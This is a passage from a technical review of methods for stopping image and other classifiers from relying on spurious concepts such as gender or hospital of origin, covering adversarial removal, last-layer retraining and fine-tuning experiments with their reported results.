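Most researchers bring the adversary in gradually or train it in advance, since an untrained adversary gives the encoder a gradient that is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky started with λ at 0 and raised it towards 1 on a fixed schedule, reaching about 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 halfway through. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary first and only then let it affect the encoder.

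### From domain adaptation to fairness

Ganin and Lempitsky designed the method for domain adaptation, where the goal is a network that works on unlabelled images from one dataset when only another dataset has labels. Their adversary guessed which dataset an image came from. In one test, they used labels for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, but none for a second set made by blending the digits with patches of colour photographs. Accuracy on the second set rose from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained with that set's labels. The method failed when the labelled images were from MNIST and the unlabelled ones were photographs of house numbers.

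Adversarial training is based on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006 and that Ganin and colleagues set out in more detail. The bound limits the error on the new dataset to the sum of the error on the labelled one, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two datasets apart, and terms for sample size and for how well any single classifier could do on both. Adversarial training aims to make the datasets harder to tell apart. The guarantee holds only if the adversary can represent every function that the head can, since a weaker adversary might miss information that the head uses.

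By 2017, researchers had begun to train the adversary to predict a demographic attribute instead of the dataset. Elazar and Goldberg tried to hide the race, gender and age of tweet authors. They reduced the adversary's accuracy to about 50%, but a new probe could still recover some of the information. The method has since also become standard in speech research, where *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* calls gradient reversal the foundational adversarial strategy but cites a case in which the plain version increased errors.

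### Hiding gender in COCO and imSitu

The best early evidence for adversarial removal comes from Wang and colleagues. They took ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to recognise objects in COCO and activities in imSitu, a collection of photographs of people doing things such as cooking or lifting. Each training set had between 22,000 and 25,000 images.

Wang and colleagues measured bias by training an attacker to predict a person's gender from the network's scores for each object or activity. On COCO, the attacker's accuracy was 70.46%. Some of that accuracy is unavoidable because men and women appear with different objects in the photographs. They therefore changed some of the true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the network's predictions, and trained another attacker on them. Its accuracy was 60.53%. The difference of 9.93 percentage points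 is the network's bias amplification, which measures how much more its predictions reveal about gender than equally inaccurate labels do.

They then attached an adversary to the encoder's last convolutional layer, just before the head, and continued training with equal numbers of men and women in each batch. Amplification fell to 4.57 points on COCO and from 20.47 to 6.63 on imSitu, which they report as cuts of 53% and 67%. F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both wrong labels and missed ones, fell by 1.21 points on COCO and 2.26 on imSitu.

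The comparison with simpler ways of hiding gender makes these results more impressive. Wang and colleagues blurred the people in the photographs, blacked out their faces, or blacked out the people altogether:

| Method | COCO amplification | COCO F1 | imSitu amplification | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.93 | 53.75 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Faces blacked out | 9.29 | 51.81 | 19.78 | 37.29 |
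| People blurred | 8.20 | 50.26 | – | – |
| People blacked out along their outlines | 5.96 | 48.72 | – | – |
| People blacked out with a box | 5.29 | 41.81 | 10.08 | 22.75 |
| Adversary on the image | 8.02 | 52.82 | 15.49 | 36.88 |
| Adversary on an earlier layer | 6.54 | 51.08 | 16.24 | 38.35 |
| Adversary on the last convolutional layer | 4.57 | 52.54 | 6.63 | 37.85 |

Blacking out faces barely helped, which suggests that the networks were picking up gender from other parts of the image. Covering each person with a box removed much more of the bias, but it also hid objects and body positions needed for the task. Wang and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the features, which lowered amplification but hurt task performance. Only the adversarial methods consistently gave less amplification than noise at the same F1.

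In the version applied to the image itself, a second network was trained to mask parts of each photograph before the classifier saw it. The masks sometimes covered a face, sometimes clothing and sometimes the whole person, while leaving objects such as a frisbee or a bench visible. The network learned to do this without a list of the parts that reveal gender, which illustrates the claim that engineers don't need to supply one.

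Training with an adversary on balanced data gave the lowest amplification of all, 2.51 points on COCO and 4.64 on imSitu. Balancing alone had not reduced amplification. The combination also lowered F1 on COCO to 38.98, compared with 42.89 for balancing alone and 53.75 for the full dataset with no defence, partly because balancing had discarded most of the images.

The attacker in this experiment used the outputs, not the features, so the results do not measure how much gender information the encoder still held. As in the balancing benchmarks, nobody had deliberately trained the starting networks to rely on the concept, so these results are also only indirect evidence about concept transfer.

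### Recent uses

Much of the recent work is in medicine, where the concept is often the hospital an image came from. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and a model that recognises the hospital may use it as a clue to the diagnosis.

Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, tested eleven pre-trained image encoders on two types of breast cancer, using 4,029 patches from the slides of four hospitals. To limit other differences between the hospitals, Zhang took slides only from white women aged 60 to 79. Zhang trained a small network on top of each encoder to produce new features, using a gradient-reversal layer with a λ of 0.5. The encoders stayed frozen, so the method is practical for someone who cannot retrain a large encoder.

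For the model UNI2-H, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, while accuracy on the type of cancer stayed at 92%. For Virchow, the hospital AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.49 and cancer accuracy stayed at 91%. The method worked less well for Phikon-v2, where the hospital AUC was still 0.76. This evidence is weakened because Zhang does not describe training a new probe on the adapted features. The low AUCs may mean only that the encoder's new layers kept the adversary used in training from identifying the hospital. The test patches also came from the same four hospitals, so the results don't show whether the models would do better at a fifth hospital.

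*Harnessing Adversarial Distillation to Customise Debiased, Disease-Specific Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses a different kind of adversary for the same problem. The researchers first train a model to recognise which site a slide came from. They then train a small breast-cancer model to imitate several large pathology models, while a gradient-reversal layer discourages it from resembling the site-recognition model.

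In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of mice from gene activity and tested on data from new sources. They used an adversary to hide sample attributes such as tissue. With the adversary on, the average error varied less from one held-out dataset to another, but R², a second measure of fit, did not improve consistently. The researchers caution that less variation does not by itself mean better predictions, and that too strong an adversary may remove useful information about age. A simple probe could still recover considerable information about the hidden attributes.

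Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, describe a related method that does not use gradient reversal. They train one encoder for each known concept, such as lipstick or heavy makeup, to find the feature directions that correspond to it. They then fine-tune the main network with a penalty on how much its loss changes along those directions. The penalty targets the network's use of a concept more directly than its encoding of that concept. They report improvements of up to 8% in worst-group accuracy and about half as much bias amplification.

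Müller and Berens compared several of these approaches on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. In the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the concept was the patient's sex. They tested oversampling of the rare groups, adversarial removal, and three methods that split the features into one part for the label and another for the concept, then penalise statistical dependence between the two. The defences improved classification when the label and the concept were strongly correlated in the training data. The best models combined oversampling with a method that changed the features, and they outperformed oversampling alone with a similar amount of computation.

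## Retraining the last layer and leaving the concept in the features

A third option is to keep the encoder fixed and retrain only the head, whose weights determine how much gender affects the answer. In the earlier toy case, setting one weight to zero fixed head B, although the features still encoded gender perfectly. On a real network, this can work only if ordinary training has produced good features for the task alongside the spurious ones.

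A small calculation shows how balanced data can lead to such a head. Suppose the encoder produces two numbers for each face. The first, *a*, is +1 for signs of old age and −1 for signs of youth, and it is right for 75% of faces of either gender. The second, *g*, is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and it is always right. On the 1,000 faces with a κ of 0.8, the head with the lowest cross-entropy loss gives each face a score of 1.10*a* + 1.39*g*. The weights are ln 3 and ln 4, the log-odds that each clue matches the label. Because the weight on *g* is larger, the score always has the same sign as *g*, so this head is right for 80% of the faces but wrong about every young man and every old woman. With the same features but four equal groups, the best head is 1.10*a*, which is right 75% of the time in every group.

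### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network on the full, unbalanced dataset with ordinary training. This step needs no concept labels.
2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder.
3. Build a small balanced set from images the network has not trained on. Keep every image in the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others. For blond hair in CelebA, the validation set has 182 blond men, so the balanced set has 728 images.
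4. Run these images through the encoder and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features. An ℓ1 penalty pushes many of the weights to exactly zero, which helps because there are more features than images.
5. Repeat the fit ten times with different random draws from the larger groups, and average the weights.

The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. The table compares the new head with the original network and with group DRO, which needs concept labels for the entire training set. All figures are percentages.

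| Benchmark | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new head | Worst group, group DRO | Average accuracy, ordinary → new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

As in the calculation above, average accuracy fell because the averages are weighted by the proportions of the training data, where the concept is a useful clue. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the weights on the features, although they accepted that better features could also help.

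### What ordinary training learns

Their first evidence came from a network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but a conflicting background could still change its prediction.

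However, that network was pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned much of what it used to recognize birds there. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained a new last layer on group-balanced data, using an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. When they trained the encoder on Waterbirds beforehand, this rose only to 92.9%. They warned against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

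A test without pre-training is more informative. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of stacked pictures. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious concept, and the bottom picture, which was harder to classify, determined the label. When the two always agreed in training, the networks used only the top digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A logistic regression trained on their features with balanced data could still classify the bottom picture well when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a car or a truck. When the correlation was 99% instead, the regression worked for all three kinds of picture. A few exceptions in the training data may be enough for the encoder to learn the harder feature.

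Izmailov and colleagues then asked whether group DRO learns better features than ordinary training. Group DRO chooses the network *f* by solving

min over *f* · max over groups *g* · [ average loss on *g* + *C*/√*n_g* ]

where *n_g* is the number of training examples in the group. The second term gives extra weight to small groups, which a network can easily memorise without learning to generalise. Among the 1,000 faces, it is *C*/20 for old men and *C*/10 for old women.

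Like reweighting, group DRO stops working once a large network has memorised its training examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, but only by adding strong regularisation or stopping training early.

Izmailov and colleagues fitted new balanced heads to encoders from both methods and compared worst-group accuracy, in per cent. Group DRO used early stopping.

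| Benchmark | Ordinary training, own head → new head | Group DRO, own head → new head |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 → 91.1 | 90.7 → 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 → 89.4 | 90.6 → 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 → 72.6 | 73.5 → 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 → 78.8 | 80.4 → 77.3 |

The two methods are up to 47 points apart with their own heads but less than two points apart with new ones, so most of group DRO's advantage came from a better head. Long training damaged the head much more than the features, since group DRO without early stopping scored only 66.3% on CelebA but reached 90.4% with a new head on the same encoder.

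The choice of source model mattered more than the training method. With ConvNext, a stronger image network pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, ordinary training and a new last layer reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

A new head can use only the information that reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important information in earlier layers. They trained the new head on features selected from every layer and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

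A new head also corrects some biases only partly. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the head on images with their natural textures removed. Training the whole network on those images gives 81.4%.

### Why a new head works

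Some later studies reported gains even when the new head was trained on data as unbalanced as the original training set. If those results hold, something other than balance must explain the improvement. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to identify it.

Their first hypothesis was based on neural collapse, in which the features of all the images in a class can shrink towards the class average late in training. The largest groups dominate that average, so the original head would be biased towards them. Images held out of training would not collapse in this way, so a new head fitted to them might settle on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which in some settings is also the best boundary for the worst group.

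Hill and colleagues found evidence against both parts. They measured collapse as the ratio of the spread of features within each class to the spread between classes. This ratio did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new heads were also still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin predicted its accuracy poorly, with correlations below 0.3 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

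They then tested whether balance explained the gains. They varied the ratio of rare-group to common-group images between 0.05 and 1 (it is 0.25 in the 1,000 faces), separately for the data used to train the network and the data used to retrain the head, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they used both sets of images to train the network that kept its original head.

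Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it reduced performance when they were less balanced. A new head trained at a given ratio also performed much like a whole network trained at that ratio. Across ratios, the correlation between the two was about 0.99 on CivilComments and above 0.9 on average on Waterbirds, but ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA.

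This also explains the puzzling earlier results. Some compared the new head with a network trained by oversampling the rarer class, which lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments and so leaves more room for improvement. On Waterbirds, the supposedly unbalanced held-out images came from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears about equally often on land and water.

Another method, automatic feature reweighting, balances the groups without using group labels. It weights each held-out image by exp(−γ*p*), where *p* is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4 and "old" as the correct label, an image of an old woman with *p* = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as an image of an old man with *p* = 0.9.

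Last-layer retraining therefore looks like rebalancing applied only to the head. It needs far fewer concept labels and much less computation than balancing the whole training set. The method depends on ordinary training learning both kinds of feature, and Hill and colleagues note that there is still no substantial theory of why this happens.

### Why the concept stays in the encoder

Deep feature reweighting cannot remove gender from the features, because it freezes the encoder after ordinary training. Ordinary training is unlikely to remove gender either. In the calculation at the start of this section, the signs of age are right only 75% of the time, so using gender keeps lowering the loss on unbalanced data however long training lasts.

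The encoder may still lose some information about gender. Izmailov and colleagues found that gender became harder to predict from the features of many of their networks during training on CelebA. On Waterbirds, they found no consistent change in how well the background could be predicted.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse the order of learning in a simpler setting. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the rule is relatively hard to learn. The third number is the spurious concept, which equals the label in a fraction κ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers and learns by ordinary gradient descent on small batches.

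They prove that the network learns the spurious concept first. Early in training, the weights on the concept and on the XOR rule grow by a similar factor at each step, but the initial push on the concept is about √*d* times larger. This part of the proof covers moderate correlations, such as κ = 0.8.

The proof for the next stage of training requires an extreme correlation, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as *d* grows. The network soon classifies the common examples confidently, so they produce almost no gradient, and it nearly stops learning the XOR rule. By the time the network would have learned XOR if the spurious concept were absent, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where concept and label agree and 0% on the exceptions.

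For moderate correlations, the evidence for the later stages comes from simulations. In runs with *d* = 100 and ten neurons, the weights on the spurious concept grew, then shrank, and several neurons began to learn the XOR rule after about 500 steps. The neurons split into one set for the rule and another for the concept, and the network never fully lost the concept. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that deep feature reweighting works by finding the neurons that learned the rule and giving them more weight. They have not proved that such a split occurs, or that the concept always remains.

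They calculate that, in a single idealised neuron, the weight on the XOR rule grows at a rate of 2κ(1 − κ) ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is 0.44 when κ is 0.8 but only 0.09 when κ is 0.99. If real networks behave similarly, then under a very strong correlation, training could stop while the useful features are still too weak for a new head to rely on, as with the cars and trucks.

### Training a new head on biased data

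The hardest test of the last-layer view is the earlier experiment in which Deng and colleagues trained new heads on CelebA's original, unbalanced photographs. They also fitted balanced heads to the same frozen encoders. All figures in the table are percentages, and the first three results columns give worst-group accuracy.

| How the encoder was trained | Own head | New balanced head | New biased head | Gender probe |
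|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.9 | 83.3 | 40.0 | 93.2 |
| Ordinary training with penalty | 54.6 | 81.3 | 44.6 | 80.0 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 80.6 | 80.2 | 42.2 | 91.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting with penalty | 81.9 | 79.8 | 44.4 | 67.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 81.3 | 40.7 | 92.5 |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0 | 84.4 | 64.1 | 72.2 |

Heads fit on balanced data scored between about 80% and 84% on every encoder, including the one from ordinary training, which supports the last-layer view. These scores depend heavily on the data used to fit the head. Without the penalty, heads fit on biased data scored about 40% on all three encoders, so group DRO had done almost nothing to protect a later user with unbalanced data.

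The penalty compares the average features of men and women who have the same hair colour:

penalty = average over classes *c* of ‖μ(*c*, men) − μ(*c*, women)‖² / *d*

Here μ is a group's average feature vector and *d* is the number of features. During training, the averages come from the current batch. A random batch of 128 CelebA images contains only about one blond man, so the method often has to use a stored average from earlier batches, which may be out of date.

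Two groups can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. If a feature were 0 for every woman and +2 or −2 equally often for men, the averages would match but the feature would still identify every man. The probe scores 72.2% for group DRO with the penalty, which is still above the roughly 60% it would score by always answering "woman", since women are the majority in CelebA.

The probe's accuracy was also a poor predictor of how a biased head would perform. Adding the penalty to deep feature reweighting lowered the probe's accuracy at predicting gender to 67.5%, below that for group DRO with the penalty, but improved the biased head by only two points.

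The protection was weaker still when the encoder could change. Deng and colleagues continued ordinary training of whole networks on the unbalanced photographs for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 42.6% for group DRO and 43.7% for deep feature reweighting. With the penalty, group DRO still fell to 44.4%. Deep feature reweighting kept 63.5% on average, but its results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 12.7 points).

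Results were mixed when the researchers froze the hair-colour encoders and trained new heads to recognise smiling. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for group DRO, but lowered it for three of the other five training methods. It also removed information that another task might need. After group DRO with the penalty, the score of a probe for lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, and that of a probe for heavy makeup fell from 85.5% to 70.2%.

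Deng and colleagues note that a probe that predicts gender does not establish that group DRO's original head used gender. The drop to 40.7% may also reflect changes in the margins or in how easily a new head can learn hair colour from the features, so they do not attribute all of it to gender. The balanced and biased heads differed in their fitting procedure as well as their data. The results are averages over three runs, and the researchers did not compare the penalty with the most closely related methods for changing features, including adversarial removal.

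### When leftover encoding matters

A formula from Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, helps to explain why the same encoder can do well with one head and badly with another. In their theoretical model, the error on the worst group is usually

Φ( ½ *r*ₛ*m*ₛ − ½ *r*ₜ*m*ₜ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The size *m*ₛ measures how far apart the average features are for examples with the same label but different values of the concept, and *r*ₛ measures how closely the head's weights line up with that difference. The other two terms are the equivalents for the real difference between classes.

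Suppose that *r*ₜ*m*ₜ is 3. The worst group's error is 31% if *r*ₛ*m*ₛ is 2 and 7% if *r*ₛ*m*ₛ is zero. Engineers can make *r*ₛ*m*ₛ zero by changing the head so that *r*ₛ is zero, or by changing the features so that *m*ₛ is zero. Park and colleagues penalise *r*ₛ*m*ₛ during training and report 91.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 89.0% for group DRO.

If a model keeps its balanced head and is never retrained, *r*ₛ stays small and the gender information left in the features matters less. Fitting a new head to unbalanced data can raise *r*ₛ again, and the damage then depends on the size of *m*ₛ. Continuing to train the whole network on such data carries the same risk.

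This makes last-layer retraining a reasonable choice for someone who controls the final model and has a few hundred images with concept labels. It is much less useful to someone who publishes an encoder for others to adapt, because each user would need to know which concept to balance and have a balanced set for their own task.

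## Does a balanced target dataset overwrite what the source model learned?

People who adapt someone else's encoder cannot change how it was trained, but they can choose the target data. Balanced target data should discourage the adapted model from relying on gender, yet experimental results differ on how well this works. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing target data in which the concept is absent, such as a set of photographs of women only, with target data in which the concept appears equally often with every label.

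### Why absence and balance differ

Salman and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how a reliance can survive adaptation. Training starts from the source model's weights, *w*. For a target example with inputs *x* and label *y* (1 for "old", 0 for "young"), the gradient of the logistic loss is

(σ(*w*·*x*) − *y*) *x*

where σ turns the score *w*·*x* into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, the prediction error, so every update is a multiple of *x*. Training therefore cannot change the weights in any direction at right angles to all the target inputs. If there are fewer target examples than input dimensions, at least one such direction must exist.

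Suppose each face has three inputs: a measure of wrinkles, a measure of grey hair, and a gender input that is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The source weights are 1, 1 and 2, so the model is strongly biased towards predicting "old" for men.

| Face | Inputs | Score | Probability of "old" | Error | Gradient on the gender weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old woman | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.82 | −0.18 | 0 |
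| Young woman | (−0.5, −1, 0) | −1.5 | 0.18 | +0.18 | 0 |
| Old man | (1, 0.5, 1) | 3.5 | 0.97 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Young man | (−0.5, −1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 | +0.62 | +0.62 |

If the target dataset contains only the two women, the gender weight stays at 2 however long training lasts. Training may eventually correct the young man's label, but only by making the other two weights larger.

With all four faces in the dataset, the average gradient on the gender weight is +0.15, so a step of size 1 lowers the weight from 2 to 1.85. If the other weights stayed the same, the gradient would reach zero only when the gender weight did, because the errors on the two men would then cancel out.

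If gender still predicts the label in the target data, as in the unbalanced photographs that Deng and colleagues used, relying on gender helps reduce the training loss, so training may preserve that reliance.

Deep networks complicate this in two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, the head is new, so the source model's reliance on a spurious concept can survive only through the features. Suppose the encoder's only useful feature is *a* + 0.5*g*, where *a* represents signs of age and *g* represents gender. A new head trained on balanced data will still give this feature a positive weight because it helps to predict age, so the head's output will also depend on gender. The head could subtract the gender part only if another feature carried gender separately. In full fine-tuning, the layers that respond to gender also process other information, so training on women alone may change the response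 to gender by accident.

### Planted and natural concepts

Salman and colleagues planted a concept by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, which cover 118 classes, without changing the labels. They borrowed the idea from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a pattern to training images so that the same pattern later triggers a chosen answer. They then adapted the network to other image collections and measured the attack success rate:

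Pr[ wrong answer with the square | right answer without it ]

A square might cause some errors just by covering part of the image, so the baseline was a network whose source data had no squares. In most of these experiments, the target images had no squares. In one, squares were spread evenly over the target classes to balance the concept.

They also tested three natural concepts:

- **People.** They trained a source model to tell dogs from cats using COCO photographs in which people appeared with every dog and no cat. The target dataset had 485 new photographs of each animal and no people.
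- **Gender.** These are the CelebA experiments on age from the start of this report. Gender was absent as a distinguishing feature from the dataset of women only, and balanced in the datasets with 80% and 50% women.
- **Tennis balls and fences.** Here they planted nothing. An ordinary ImageNet network treats a round yellow shape as a sign of a tennis ball, and a chain pattern as a sign of a chain-link fence. They adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes that include neither object, and then pasted the shapes onto the test pictures.

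The table shows whether the adapted model still relied on the concept more than a comparison model did. For tennis balls and fences, the comparison model was a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

| Concept | In the target data | Fixed-feature transfer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Absent | Yes | Yes, but less |
| Yellow square | Balanced | Yes | No |
| People with dogs | Absent | Yes | Yes |
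| Gender, women only | Absent | Yes | Yes |
| Gender, 80% or 50% women | Balanced | Yes | Yes |
| Tennis-ball and fence patterns | Absent | Yes | Yes |

The results for the square match the linear argument well. Some reliance on the square survived full fine-tuning when the target data contained no squares. Full fine-tuning removed that reliance when the square was balanced in the target data, but training only a new head could not.

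Strengthening the planted correlation by adding squares to more of the dog images made the source model more sensitive to the squares, but the adapted models showed no clear trend. The reliance on squares transferred even when only a small percentage of the source images had them.

The CIFAR-10 result shows that a large target dataset does not necessarily overwrite what the source model learned. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, but pasting a chain pattern onto the test pictures still pushed the adapted network's answers towards one class. The network trained from scratch still spread its answers almost evenly over the ten classes.

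Gender in the balanced datasets is the exception to the linear argument, since the reliance persisted after full fine-tuning. The paper's main text describes the chart of the balanced case as showing equal numbers of men and women, but the appendix says it shows the dataset with 80% women. The conclusion holds either way because, according to the appendix, the reliance transferred in all three datasets with both methods of adaptation.

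### Bird feeders and concept-wise fine-tuning

Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, found a similar problem without planting a concept. They compared a network trained from scratch on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with one pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CUB. The network trained from scratch correctly classified 3.08% of the test images that the fine-tuned network got wrong. Any two networks will classify some images differently, so not all of these errors come from the source model.

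In one example, a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch both correctly named the species in a photograph that was blurred except for the bird's head and tail. When a patch containing a bird feeder was also revealed, the fine-tuned network changed to a wrong answer and the other did not. The proposed explanation is a correlation in ImageNet between feeders and the heads of another kind of bird.

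Their remedy treats the source dataset as a confounder, a common cause that affects both the features *F* and the predicted label *Y*. The standard way to remove a confounder's influence requires access to it, and few people have access to the source data. Yang and colleagues therefore use front-door adjustment, which estimates the effect of *F* on *Y* through an intermediate variable *Z*:

*p*(*Y* | do(*F*)) = Σ_*z* *p*(*z* | *F*) Σ_*f* *p*(*f*) *p*(*Y* | *f*, *z*)

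Here "do" means setting the features directly instead of observing them, and *Z* stands for sets of image patches. The inner sum averages over the features that images generally have, so a particular image's features affect the answer only through the selected patches. In practice, attention layers approximate both sums, and an extra penalty limits how much information from *F* passes through.

The full method raised accuracy on CUB from 78.0% to 85.0%, but most of the gain came from parts other than the correction for spurious features. Yang and colleagues also trained the network to bring images of the same class closer together and to make better use of features it had learned poorly from ImageNet, and those changes alone raised accuracy to 84.9%. Across eight datasets, the correction raised average accuracy by only 0.08 points. It helped more when target data were scarce, raising accuracy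 from 58.2% to 60.7% with 15% of the CUB training images. They measured only overall accuracy, not accuracy for separate groups, so these figures do not show how much the network still relied on feeders or other backgrounds.

### Do frozen layers explain the disagreement?

Wang and Russakovsky corrected inherited bias using the target data. They attributed the more persistent bias that Salman and colleagues found to frozen layers. Freezing clearly affects reliance on the yellow square, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because reliance on people, gender and the ImageNet patterns all survived when no layers were frozen.

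Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) ran the best test of the frozen-layers explanation in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a tiny box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the class, so that a network could identify the class from the box's position. They trained a ResNet-18 on data in which 60% of the images had a box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes.

The table gives the results in per cent. The last column shows how often the network's answer matched the box when the picture behind it came from another class. A network that ignored the box would score about 10% there and about the same in each of the other columns.

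| Adaptation | No box | Box in its usual place | Box in a random place | Answer follows the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| New last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| New last layer, then full fine-tuning | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

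The network still relied heavily on the box after full fine-tuning. Tests on clean pictures alone would have shown a respectable score of 75.7% and no sign of the problem.

In separate experiments lasting 100 epochs, a large initial learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) removed the reliance on the box, while small and medium rates did not. Lubana and colleagues warn that large steps can also destroy the source model's useful features. Fine-tuning also changed the network's behaviour when every source picture had a box. That source model had learned nothing useful about the objects, so it had to learn new features to classify clean pictures.

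To explain these results, they mix the weights of two networks in different proportions. If the loss stays low for every mixture, the networks are linearly connected. Their experiments suggest that networks without such a connection rely on different properties of the input. After gentle fine-tuning, the adapted network was still connected to its source model and still used the box.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the paper's own method, deliberately breaks the connection. One penalty raises the mixtures' loss on pictures with boxes to about 1. Another pulls together the average features of pictures with and without boxes in the same class. On CIFAR-10, the method almost eliminated reliance on the box. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was still 65.0% with the usual box and 42.7% without one. The method also needs pictures with boxes, so it has information that the other methods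 in the table lack.

These experiments show that a model can keep relying on a spurious concept even when no layers are frozen, but they tested only target data that lacked the concept. The result for a new last layer has the same limit. Deep feature reweighting needs balanced data, so the poor result on box-free pictures is not evidence against that method.

That leaves the balanced CelebA data as the real conflict with Wang and Russakovsky. Salman and colleagues used 10,000 target faces, more than the 4,096 or so at which Wang and Russakovsky's source models became equally biased for bags under the eyes. Several differences between the studies could account for this:

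- **What the source model learned.** Salman and colleagues trained theirs on the same task, judging age, with data that taught it to associate men with "old". Wang and Russakovsky's most biased source model had learned to recognise gender, but nobody had taught it to associate gender with eyebags. An existing association may be harder to remove than a feature that is merely available.
- **The network.** Salman and colleagues used ResNet-18. When they repeated the yellow-square experiment with clean CIFAR-10 data, every other architecture they tried seemed more robust under full fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky used ResNet-50.
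- **The learning rate.** Wang and Russakovsky searched over five learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.1, and generally chose the one with the lowest validation loss. Salman and colleagues used 0.05 for CelebA.
- **The standard of success.** Salman and colleagues counted any extra sensitivity to gender compared with a model from a balanced source. Wang and Russakovsky looked for a large reduction in the gap between men and women at little cost in accuracy. A small remaining effect would satisfy both descriptions.

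The earlier chest X-ray result is limited evidence in this dispute because the target data in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* were neither free of the concept nor balanced. The study also measured the focus of one attention head, a component that selects which parts of an image to draw on. Switching off that head and two similar ones changed the prediction for 9.8% of the affected images and 11.7% of the others. The network may therefore have attended to the text without using it much, or other components may have carried the same information.

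### Bias in CLIP before and after adaptation

Many image systems now start from CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and training gives an image and its own caption similar vectors. This allows zero-shot classification, in which a user classifies a photograph without further training by checking whether its vector is closer to that of "a photo of a nurse" or "a photo of a pilot".

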